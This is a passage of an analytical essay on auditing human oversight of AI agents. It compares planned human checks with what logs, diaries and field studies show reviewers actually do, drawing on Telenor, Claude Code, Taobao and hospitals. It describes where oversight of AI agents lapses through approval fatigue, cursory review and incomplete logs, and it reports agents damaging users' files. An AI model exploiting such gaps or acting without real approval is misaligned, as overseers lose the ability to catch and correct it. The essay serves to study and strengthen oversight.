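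*California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the state's law applies from 1 January 2027 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a limit of one business day for callbacks. Since January 2026, a narrower California law has required food delivery platforms to offer a human representative when automation cannot resolve a problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* reported in 2025 that EU consumers had no general right of this kind.

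This handoff is easy to draw. An arrow labeled "15 minutes" runs from the customer's request to an employee in the onstage row, and a second arrow leads to a scheduled callback. To test the handoff, a company could have testers pose as customers and ask for a human at different hours, including Sunday evening. It should also count how many promised callbacks took place.

The company should look at individual waits as well as the average. In the queue described earlier, with μ = 10 cases finished and λ = 6 requests arriving per hour, the average wait of 9 minutes is comfortably under the limit. But if the employee serves customers in order, the share who wait longer than t hours is

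(λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t).

With t = 0.25, or 15 minutes, this comes to 0.6 × e^(−1), or about 22%. At 8 requests an hour it is 49%, and at 9 it is 70%. Long waits would not necessarily break the law, which requires a good-faith effort and allows callbacks, but they would show that the arrow on the blueprint represents, at best, a typical customer's experience.

A quick answer also does little for a refused customer if the employee cannot overturn the refusal. The test customers should therefore bring a few clearly wrong refusals and see whether anyone corrects them.

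### Finding departures from the plan

The person named as overseer may not actively oversee the system, and the organisation may not realise this. The ICO questioned more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a law firm's summary, reports that they often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that many probably did not realise their decisions were solely automated. If Pan and colleagues had surveyed these employers, some might honestly have answered that a human was in the loop.

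The UK rules also give companies a reason to overstate the human role, because the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved. A lender that mistakes a glance for a meaningful review may therefore fail to tell refused applicants that they can ask for a person to intervene. Those applicants would miss out on a proper human check before the decision and might never learn that they could have had one afterwards.

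Still, an auditor needs the stated plan, even if it doesn't reliably describe practice, because a log alone can't show whether oversight has lapsed. The refund shop's log shows that 900 decisions a day never reach a person. That is an unnoticed lapse if a supervisor is supposed to sample 50 of those decisions every day, but not if the shop's policy is to let the agent decide them alone, although that policy may be unwise.

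Some plans are easier to check for compliance than others. A 15-minute limit is easy to check with a stopwatch, and a rule that a person must review every decision before it takes effect is easy to check if the company keeps good records. "Effective" oversight, the standard in Article 14, is much harder to check until someone defines it as specific actions. An employer preparing for December 2027 could start by writing down which documents the overseer should open before each rejection and how long that should take.

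## Comparing the planned journey with the record of what happened

If an employer has written down which documents an overseer should open, it has a planned journey for its staff and can compare that plan with what happens in individual cases. Service researchers developed a method for making this comparison with broadband customers long before companies deployed AI agents. The method takes more work than checking that a log has an entry for every step.

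### Following customers one at a time

Halvorsrud, Kvale and Følstad (2016), in *Improving Service Quality through Customer Journey Analysis*, describe a method they developed at the telecommunications company Telenor. It has five phases:

1. Choose the service and the type of customer, and decide where the journey starts and ends.
2. Model the planned touchpoints by interviewing staff, reading the letters customers receive, examining the company's systems and posing as a customer.
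3. Recruit real customers just after their first touchpoint. They keep a diary of every contact with the company while researchers track their cases in its systems. A final interview goes back over the whole journey.
4. Rebuild each customer's actual journey from these sources and compare it with the plan.
5. Look for deviations that recur across customers, find the causes and suggest remedies.

In the main example, the researchers followed customers who bought mobile broadband by telephone. The plan had nine touchpoints, including separate letters for the SIM card and its PIN code and a parcel containing the modem. The researchers recruited 39 customers and reconstructed the journeys of the 23 who returned their diaries. Of these, 16 completed the process and kept their subscription. None of the journeys matched the plan, and no two were the same. The completed journeys averaged 12 touchpoints,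 three more than planned.

A 49-year-old customer never received the welcome letter, which would have told her to wait for a PIN. The modem arrived before the PIN did, so her first attempt to install it failed. She got a PIN from the call centre, failed again, and took her laptop to a local electronics shop that had no part in the service, where an employee got her online.

The comparison showed that an error in Telenor's dispatch procedures was delaying the welcome letter for most customers. The company set out to correct it, and a year later the researchers found far fewer touchpoints in the wrong order and fewer calls for help. This is good evidence that comparing a plan with individual cases can expose a broken step. However, the study had no comparison group, and the step was a letter rather than a human check.

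Simpler methods would have missed some of what the researchers found. A subcontractor provided two of the nine planned touchpoints, and the researchers learned of them only by posing as customers. A satisfaction survey would have been reassuring, since 11 of the 16 customers who finished rated the experience "good", including the woman with the laptop. A survey would be even less likely to reveal that nobody checked an AI agent's refund, because a customer who gets the money quickly has little reason to complain.

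In a similar study of fixed broadband, only one of 16 completed journeys matched the plan. All this evidence comes from small samples at one company and from services whose steps have a fairly fixed order.

The refund shop could use the method by following cases from the moment a request arrives and having both the customer and the reviewer keep diaries. It should choose some cases from each path, because 20 requests picked at random would include only about two that the agent flags.

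### Adding process mining

Diaries take too much work to use with thousands of customers. *How service providers can utilize process mining on customer journeys* (Hansson, Angel and colleagues, 2021) used Telenor's system records instead. Process mining software needs a case number, a label and a time for each event. It uses these to draw a map of the routes people took, with the number of people on each.

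Researchers mapped two short journeys in which business customers activated a new SIM card. They found unintended deviations for 10–25% of customers, mostly people who needed help from customer service. In the first journey, Telenor sent a text message directing customers to its self-service app and website, and 90% finished without human help. In the second, which had no text message, 75% did.

Hansson and colleagues conclude that the message had a significant effect. That may well be true, but the two journeys also differed in other ways. The first group had to change cards to keep using a banking login, and the second had ordered replacements for reasons such as a lost phone. The data for the two journeys also came from different months. Sending the message to a random half of the customers on one journey would have been a much better test.

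Some of the study's data problems would be serious in an audit of oversight. The first journey began with 7,500 customers, but the researchers removed everyone with no recorded events, which left 4,934. The missing third could include people who never activated their card. Similarly, a refund that nobody reviewed has no review event, so an analyst who started from the shop's review log would see only the refunds that were reviewed. The analyst should start from the list of all refund decisions. Hansson and colleagues also recommend a start event that covers the whole sample.

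Telenor's records could also make one call look like several, because a call passed between employees took up several rows. Similarly, if three employees forwarded an escalated refund without reading it, an oversight log might appear to show three human checks.

*Connecting the Digital Dots* (2026) compared customer journeys rebuilt from a provider's internal data with an investigation that involved the customers. The data captured 89% of the planned touchpoints but only 33% of the unplanned ones. Problems tended to arise where a customer passed from one organisation to another, which is also where the provider could see least.

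If those rates applied to an average mobile broadband journey, with nine planned touchpoints and three unplanned ones, the log would show eight of the planned touchpoints and one of the unplanned ones. Unplanned touchpoints would make up a quarter of the actual journey but only a ninth of the logged one. A company that relied on the log would think its service followed the plan more closely than it did.

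Diaries have the opposite bias. In the mobile broadband study, customers recorded 54% of all touchpoints but 70% of the unplanned ones, probably because problems are more memorable, so it makes sense to use both methods. *Customer Journeys and Process Mining* (Halvorsrud, Mannhardt and colleagues, 2024) recommends studying a small sample of individual journeys first and using the results to plan the process mining.

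### The four deviations applied to oversight

The 2016 study grouped departures from the plan into four types. Applying these types to oversight is new and untested. It also requires a wider definition of "touchpoint", because the original definition covers only events the customer encounters, and the refund shop's customers never see the reviewer.

| Deviation | In the broadband study | In the refund shop |
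|---|---|---|
| Unplanned touchpoint | The customer takes her laptop to a local shop | A warehouse employee spots a wrong refund and asks the reviewer to stop it |
| Wrong order | The modem arrives before the PIN | The supervisor approves a $900 refund after the agent has paid it |
| Failed touchpoint | The installation does not work | The reviewer overturns a refund, but the payment system ignores the change |
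| Missing touchpoint | The welcome letter never arrives | The agent pays a flagged refund that nobody reviewed |

An unplanned touchpoint may help the customer while suggesting a gap in the plan. If the warehouse employee catches a wrong refund every week, the shop depends on a check that is not on its blueprint and will lose that check when the employee leaves.

Software can find some of these deviations automatically through conformance checking, which compares a model of a process with its log. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) describes one form, called alignment, which pairs each planned step with a recorded event where possible. Take the refund that the supervisor approved too late:

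| Planned step | Recorded event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests approval | Agent requests approval | Match |
| Supervisor approves | None | Planned step missing |
| Agent pays | Agent pays | Match |
| None | Supervisor approves | Event not in the plan |

The late approval appears as one missing step and one extra event. Software that looked only for extra events would find the late approval but miss an approval that never happened. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* proposes a method with this limitation and leaves missing steps to future work. Finding failed touchpoints requires a more detailed log that records both the reviewer's decision and whether it took effect.

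None of the four types clearly covers an approval given without looking. It could be called a failed touchpoint because the result is not what the shop wanted. But a broadband customer knows when an installation has failed, whereas this approval arrives on time and in the right order, and it releases the payment. Conformance checking would show that all 100 of the shop's daily reviews matched the plan, including the 60 that the reviewer only glanced at.

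It would be clearer to add a fifth type, the empty touchpoint, for a step that takes place as planned but without the attention it was meant to provide. Finding one requires evidence beyond the fact that the step occurred, such as which documents the reviewer opened or whether they catch planted errors.

### Process mining of agent logs

AI agents are in one respect easier to study than broadband customers, because most of what they do passes through software. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and compared logging methods by whether they capture, for example, the agent's inputs and results, its stated reasoning, and the permissions that determine whether an action is allowed. They warn that even a detailed log may not be enough to support an analyst's claim.

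A company can log an agent's calls from inside the agent's own software or record them at an outside boundary, such as a payment tool. The refund shop should prefer the outside record for payments, because it does not depend on the agent's software reporting its actions correctly.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) proposes recording approvals and handoffs in the same ordered log as the agent's other actions. It deals with workflows that break a policy even though each step complies, like the two $450 lamp refunds that together exceeded the shop's approval limit. An analyst can detect the lamp violation only if the log links both refunds to the same order.

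Comparing an agent's log with a plan is harder when there is no detailed plan. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) treats its analysis as process mining of agent records, but notes that the process emerges from the model's decisions and is not defined in advance. Fournier and colleagues face the same difficulty.

When studying oversight, the analyst can avoid much of this difficulty by attaching each check to an action, as on the blueprint, and searching the log for payments that brought an order's total refunds above $500 without prior approval.

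Logs can also help with planning. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses a multinational company's purchasing log of 251,734 cases to estimate when a simulated agent should escalate and how many times people would have to step in per case. A company could use such estimates to decide how many reviewers to hire before launch, but the estimates would not show how carefully those reviewers worked.

None of this work appears to have compared a planned human check with what reviewers did in a running service. The largest published records of how people oversee agents come from a company that sells an agent.

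### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's AI, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users could switch on full auto-approval, and they could interrupt the agent at any time.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

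Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. This handoff does not depend on the user watching, but Claude has to recognise that it needs help. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

These figures could mean that oversight lapses with experience, as people get tired of approving actions, switch the requests off and stop checking. Anthropic favours another interpretation, that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A new user who has just approved an action has little reason to interrupt it.

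The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading, but not as strongly as it seems to. The published figures do not separate interruptions in auto-approved sessions from those in other sessions. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is

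0.40 × 0% + 0.60 × 15% = 9%.

This matches the published rate, even though nobody in the example is watching the auto-approved sessions.

Longer turns could have a similar effect. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting in any minute, the chance of interruption is 5% for a one-minute turn and 9% for a turn of about 1 minute 50 seconds. A user who gave the agent longer tasks would interrupt a larger share of turns without watching any more closely. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

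Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that everyone in it had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was an unusually heavy user. Such people may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much each of them changed.

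Other data would also help to separate the two readings.

| What to measure | If people have moved to watching | If oversight has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per minute in auto-approved sessions | About as many as in other sessions, or more | Very few |
| Time from a mistake to the interruption | Short enough to limit the damage | Long, or the user finds out after the turn ends |
| Share of the agent's serious mistakes that the user catches | Stays level or rises with experience | Falls with experience |

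Anthropic could probably calculate the first row from records it already has. The third row is the most important and the hardest to calculate, because someone has to find the mistakes that users missed.

Each reading is probably true of some people, and perhaps both are true of the same person on different days. A blueprint should therefore say who is supposed to watch the agent when its actions are auto-approved, and what they should be able to see, rather than treat auto-approval as proof that nobody is overseeing it.

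Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue.

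The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The rejection rates are more telling, since users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of permission requests. People evidently do push back when the agent asks about something they care about and can understand, though plans may also contain more to object to than single commands.

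The same article offers better evidence from an experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command that the researchers had planted. Anthropic was explaining why it would replace many approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), his comment on the article, he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

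The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions for which no request appeared. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A company that reported only its approval rate would leave out the sessions with the least human checking.

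Since 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default. The check blocks actions it classifies as risky. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A July blueprint that showed a developer approving every command may therefore have been wrong by September, even if the team hadn't decided to change anything.

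In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of developers by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 48% of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired. An agent that learned from such approvals to ask less often would make a temporary lapse in oversight permanent.

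In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's account of watching. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to do this more, and there was no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

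Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code, 61% still often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a small difference that could easily be chance. A blueprint should therefore have separate boxes for approving actions and reviewing code, especially since an agent can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any sign of it in the code.

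Approval requests can also be too obscure to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative approval requests to 31. In one case, the request showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but approving it let any code in the script run. Because the paper analysed only reports of harm, it does not show how often approval goes wrong.

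### Falling scrutiny or better code

Fatigue and justified trust are hard to tell apart in activity records from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from each person's earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth.

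The researchers consider three explanations: reviewers learned from experience that the code was good, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or they approved out of habit. They favour habit, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments. They also found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

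The fall in comments is weaker evidence for habit than Yu and colleagues suggest. A reviewer comments mainly on problems, so better code should bring more approvals and fewer comments, even if the reviewer reads every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality over time. With one, they could check whether reviewers were missing more faults.

The researchers also found that the typical time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. They think the code mostly spent longer waiting in a queue, so an auditor who used those hours to measure care could wrongly conclude that reviewers had become more thorough.

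### What a log can prove about a handoff

A good log can settle some questions about a handoff and leave others open.

| Question | What a log can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone decide in time? | An approval from a particular account came before the payment | That the account's owner gave it, or thought about it |
| Did they look at the evidence? | Someone opened the customer's photograph | That they understood it |
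| Did they have enough time? | The case was open too briefly for anyone to read it | That someone who kept it open for longer was reading |
| Did the decision count? | The system cancelled the payment after the reviewer refused it | That refusing it was right |
| Was anyone watching? | Someone interrupted the agent | That nobody was watching when there was no interruption |

The time a reviewer spends on a case is better evidence that they skipped some of it than that they read it all. Suppose a refund case contains 400 words and the reviewer reads 250 words a minute. Reading it takes 96 seconds, so a reviewer who closes it after 30 seconds cannot have read it all. A reviewer who leaves it open for ten minutes may have read it twice or may have been doing something else.

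These conclusions depend on the log being complete. If the shop's software records reviews only when the reviewer clicks "save", a missing entry could mean a skipped review or a forgotten click. Many teams have no such record. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

A log also does not show what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) identifies this as a general problem for software that learns from process records. If the shop's reviewer refuses a refund, the log will not show whether paying it would have been a mistake. To find out, someone has to examine the evidence again or hear from the customer.

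Some oversight isn't recorded in the log. A warehouse employee who notices a wrong refund may tell the reviewer in person, and the log will then list the reviewer as the person who caught it. An auditor would have to watch them work, or ask them, to learn who noticed it first.

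## Field studies of people who work alongside deployed systems

Several researchers have interviewed drivers, attended hospital meetings and observed developers at work, and they describe much human work that nobody had planned. The people they studied do the jobs that a blueprint's human rows describe, so the studies help show what those rows leave out. None of the researchers set out to test a service blueprint, however, and some of the systems they studied are too simple to count as AI agents.

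### Drivers on a ride-pooling service

Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a shared-ride service that Hyundai Motor Group operates in South Korea. Its vehicles carry several passengers at once and have no fixed route. An automated system decides who shares a vehicle, what route it takes and who gets off first, and it revises the route as new requests arrive. The drivers, who are employees, carry out these decisions in front of the passengers they affect. Passengers can rate each ride, and the ratings count towards the driver's evaluation.

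Much of the friction drivers described came from decisions that were correct by the system's standard. A detour to pick up one passenger may be efficient for the service as a whole but make another passenger late for work. The study, published in October 2026, identifies four ways drivers dealt with this friction.

Drivers judged how annoyed a passenger was likely to be before the passenger complained. One described watching a passenger's reaction in the mirror as soon as a detour appeared on the screen. Drivers worried more about a long delay than a small change of route.

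Frustrated passengers blamed the driver for a late arrival because, unlike the system, the driver was there in person. One driver apologised "like I'm the one who's late", fearing that the passenger would otherwise delete the app.

Drivers explained the system's decisions to passengers. They had little training in how the system worked and little access to the reasons for its decisions, so they drew on experience to give plausible explanations. One told passengers that someone else had joined the ride, and another said the route was the most efficient overall. These explanations may have been right, but the drivers often had no way to check.

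They also adjusted how they carried out the decisions. Some took shortcuts or let passengers off near a designated stop instead of at it. One admitted to speeding to make up for accumulated delays.

Sohn and colleagues conclude that this work leaves no trace in performance metrics, system logs or formal job descriptions. This is convincing for the first three practices, but adjustments can leave a partial trace, as they acknowledge. A log may record that the driver missed a stop but not why, so a driver who was helping a passenger may look disobedient. The findings come from interviews at one service, so they do not show how often drivers did any of this or what passengers thought of it.

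### Whether adjusting a route counts as oversight

A driver who takes a shortcut seems to meet much of the definition of human oversight, because the driver watches what the routing system is doing while it runs and changes the result. If a blueprint had one row for the system and another for the driver, a mapper might reasonably draw an arrow between them labeled "override".

There are good reasons not to count the drivers' changes as oversight. Oversight is meant to reduce risk, and the drivers were mostly trying to prevent complaints. Speeding, for example, pleases the passenger but makes the journey more dangerous. The drivers also lacked consistent authority to make these changes, which is one of Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective intervention. Finally, the changes affected only how the driver carried out the system's decision, not the decision itself.

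The system also learns little from drivers' departures from the route. Suppose drivers skip the same stop thirty times in a month because it is on the wrong side of a busy road. Someone who knew the reason could move the stop, but the log records only thirty departures, and the system sends the next driver to the same place.

One practical test is whether the operator would approve if it knew what the driver was doing and why. If it would approve of drop-offs on the safer side of the road, the service has a useful human check that nobody has written down, and the operator should authorise it. The operator would clearly not approve of speeding. If it would discipline the driver for an action, it cannot also claim the driver's judgement in taking that action as a safeguard.

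The driver's check is unwritten, like the warehouse employee's check for wrong refunds, so it may end when the driver leaves. If a replacement followed every instruction exactly, the log would show an improvement even though the check had been lost.

### Authority in a chatbot project

The drivers had too little formal authority for what they did. In a study of a customer-support chatbot, formal roles were a poor guide to who made the decisions. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) analysed diaries by two engineers who built the chatbot for a software company, and interviews with eight AI experts from universities and industry.

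The chatbot's first version retrieved passages from bilingual manuals and used them to write answers. These answers often differed from how support staff solved the same problems. The engineers rebuilt the chatbot around human-written troubleshooting procedures and gave support staff a website where they could update topics, record unresolved questions and see what the chatbot did not cover.

Suksakul and colleagues describe oversight "less as a single checkpoint than as recurring organizational work". The study's diaries and interviews showed that people negotiated authority based on their expertise, their confidence in the system's output and the task at hand, often outside their formal roles. Requirements also changed as technical, product and compliance staff argued over them. When automatic scores conflicted with the judgement of people who knew the work, teams had to decide which to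 believe.

The job title in the "who receives it" entry beside a handoff may match the organisation chart without identifying the person who receives it in practice. Anyone filling in that entry would do better to ask who settled the last five disagreements about the chatbot's answers. If the same support worker settled four of them without any formal power to do so, the company depends on that person more than its blueprint shows.

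The blueprint should also include the website. Support staff who correct a topic oversee many future conversations at once, without interrupting any of them. Without their corrections, the chatbot would keep answering from old procedures.

The paper's evidence is less detailed than its conclusions. It groups its material into broad themes and describes few specific disputes, so readers cannot see who overruled whom or whether the result was good. The engineers wrote their diaries retrospectively, and the diaries end with an internal trial and preparation for deployment. The study is therefore better evidence of how people decide who has authority while building a system than of how they use that authority a year later.

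### Nurses and hospital alerts

*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how Duke University's hospital brought Sepsis Watch into daily use. The system estimates an emergency patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection that is hard to diagnose early.

In the planned workflow, according to Royer's 2020 summary of the study, the system processed a patient's health record and sent its result to an iPad application. A rapid response nurse read the alert and told the emergency doctor, who decided whether to begin treatment. The application then tracked the treatment until it was complete.

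The difficult step was the conversation between nurse and doctor. The nurses had not seen the patients, and the system could show them who was at risk but not why. They also had to raise a diagnosis with doctors who outranked them. Some of these doctors thought sepsis was not a priority for their department and felt that the alerts limited their discretion.

Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a discussion with a nurse practitioner and a manager from the project, describes how the nurses made the calls work. They used what they knew about staff schedules, gauged doctors' moods by asking how they were, and applied their own clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new system had disrupted working relationships that somebody then had to mend.

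A blueprint that correctly showed "nurse calls doctor" would not show that the call depended on tact, or that a replacement nurse with the same iPad might get a worse response. Hospital managers believed Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care, but Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds, regardless of what the alerts contributed. The hospital could have investigated this by having nurses stop using the alerts for some periods and make regular reminder calls instead.

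Elish was close to the project and co-wrote the development team's own account of it, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). This closeness probably helped with access, but it makes the study less independent.

Another hospital study, *Dismembering organisation* (Bailey, Pierides and colleagues, 2020), compares two ways of arranging the human work. It followed two English hospitals as they introduced an algorithm to detect acute kidney injury. The algorithm, which is simple by current standards, compares a blood measurement with the patient's earlier results and raises a warning if the change is large enough. The researchers observed for 37 days, carried out 49 interviews and drew a process map for each hospital.

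| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The national version, which missed some cases | Its own version, meant to miss none but raise more false alarms |
| Who handled a warning first | Ward staff, prompted by the electronic record | Two specialist nurses, who checked every warning |
| What happened without earlier results | Ward staff had to notice and search for them | A specialist nurse judged whether to search or act at once |
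| Where a missed case might surface | In a discussion at shift handover | The design aimed to prevent missed cases |

Hospital X assessed about 200 blood tests a day and expected about 40 possible cases. Its system dealt well with false alarms because the record included a prompt for staff to confirm each diagnosis. A missed case produced no prompt, so staff could catch it only if someone suspected a kidney problem unprompted. The refund shop has the same difficulty with wrong refunds that the agent does not flag.

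The hospital tried to cover this gap by adding kidney injury to the twice-daily "safety huddles" where staff handed over patients. The huddles were on the process map, but in practice they varied from ward to ward, staff often struggled to find someone with the time and knowledge to lead them, and discussion did not always lead to timely action. This is one of the better field examples of a human safeguard that looked sounder on a map than it was. People learned of these weaknesses, which were not visible on the map, from the wards' reports during the improvement programme.

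Hospital Y's arrangement was easier to oversee because named nurses handled each warning and could explain what they had done, but it required two extra specialists and more checking of false alarms. Bailey and colleagues studied how the hospitals organised the work and did not study whether patients did better, so the comparison does not show that Hospital Y's arrangement was worth the extra staff and checking.

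Later accounts suggest that nurses still do much of this work. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that nurses "still carry the risk" when alerts misfire or come without an explanation. *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise*, a study of nurses working with or "around" a prediction algorithm, argues that the emotions people experience and manage help shape their expertise. If so, moving an experienced nurse to another ward could weaken a check that depends on that expertise, even if the hospital fills the post the same day.

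### Support workers who take over from an agent

The best evidence on escalation from an AI agent comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers. The company randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that handled standard requests while still handling other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

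Each of the agent's chats had a designated human supervisor, who could watch it and take over. Software also monitored the chats and escalated those that seemed likely to fail. The researchers could therefore compare what happened after handoffs started by the software with what happened after those started by the supervisor. They also matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats to a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

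| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor took over first | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.52 |
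| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The lengths in this table differ from those in the paper because the paper reports log-scale estimates as percentages. For example, it reports an estimate of −0.646 as chats being 64.6% shorter, but e^(−0.646) is 0.52, so they were about 48% shorter.

Workers recovered well from technical problems, but much less well when software called them in to help a frustrated customer. Wang and colleagues argue that these handoffs came too late and that workers then made less effort. The evidence on timing is fairly good, since these escalations tended to come later in the conversation than others. But customers who became frustrated with an AI agent might have been harder to please even if a person had helped them from the start. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, but this could not fully account for such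 differences between customers, so the drop of 0.93 probably overstates the harm of a late handoff.

The difference in effort is also smaller than the paper's language suggests. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over a frustrated customer's chat, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. Their share of the whole conversation was much lower, at 43% compared with 65%, but this is partly because the agent had chatted for longer before they took over. Workers also sought less information and offered fewer solutions in frustrated customers' chats, though they showed about as much empathy.

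The bottom row matters more for oversight than the paper's emphasis on frustrated customers would suggest. Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating gives an approximate overall fall of 0.45 points. The chats that nobody took over account for

0.35 × 0.86 = 0.30

of that, or about two-thirds. Customers in these chats did not come back more often with the same problem, so the agent may have solved their problems in a way they disliked. Supervisors may have read these chats and sensibly left them alone, or they may never have looked. Alibaba's activity logs record when a worker views a conversation, so the company could find out.

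Supervisors were watching some of the time, because they took over 1,362 chats before the software raised an alarm. Workers in both groups averaged about three simultaneous chats. Those with the agent switched away less often from the chats they had to handle themselves, and customers rated those chats slightly higher. The agent seems to have freed some of the workers' attention, and they gave at least part of it to the chats it did not handle. A blueprint that covered only the agent's chats would not show this.

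The agent is more than two years old, and newer models might frustrate fewer customers, but someone would still have to choose when a person takes over. A mapper should record how many messages a customer has usually exchanged with the agent before the takeover and how long the customer waits for the employee.

People also check an AI's work when it only assists them. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) visited a Chinese power company's call centre for a week and interviewed 13 workers. The assistant transcribed calls, filled in forms and warned workers about emotion in the conversation. Workers found the transcripts useful but had to correct many of the forms. One said that accepting the system's suggestions without checking would lead to "many errors".

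The workers Qin and colleagues studied largely ignored the system's emotion warnings. One worker said that the system judged tone by loudness and often mistook an ordinary voice for a bad attitude. A blueprint that showed these warnings as a safeguard would include something that workers had, quite reasonably, stopped using. Qin and colleagues did not check the logs to see how often this happened, but they suggest doing so in future work.

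### Developers who supervise coding agents

The activity records for coding agents do not show whether experienced users watch the actions they approve automatically. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu questioned 17 developers, most of them experienced, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into limiting it beforehand, planning with it and reviewing the result.

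Many of these developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less reason to watch. Restarting was also sometimes easier than correcting an agent halfway through. A blueprint that places the main human check during the agent's run may put it where these developers checked least.

Their reviews varied too. One developer read and approved every line. Another looked at the agent's plan and the final result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary. These shortcuts are reasonable when the plan is detailed or the tests are good, but an agent can depart from its plan, and a test can miss an important case.

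One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A log would not show that the developer lacked the knowledge to recognise some errors, so the record beside a handoff should include what the reviewer is competent to judge.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with 99 survey responses, found somewhat more active oversight. Experienced developers planned carefully, supervised actively and gave agents only a few tasks at a time, though they did not always read the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found a good deal of control and incomplete reading, so the two studies agree more than they seem to. Neither result should be taken to represent developers in general, because one study describes experienced developers,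 and in the other, 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

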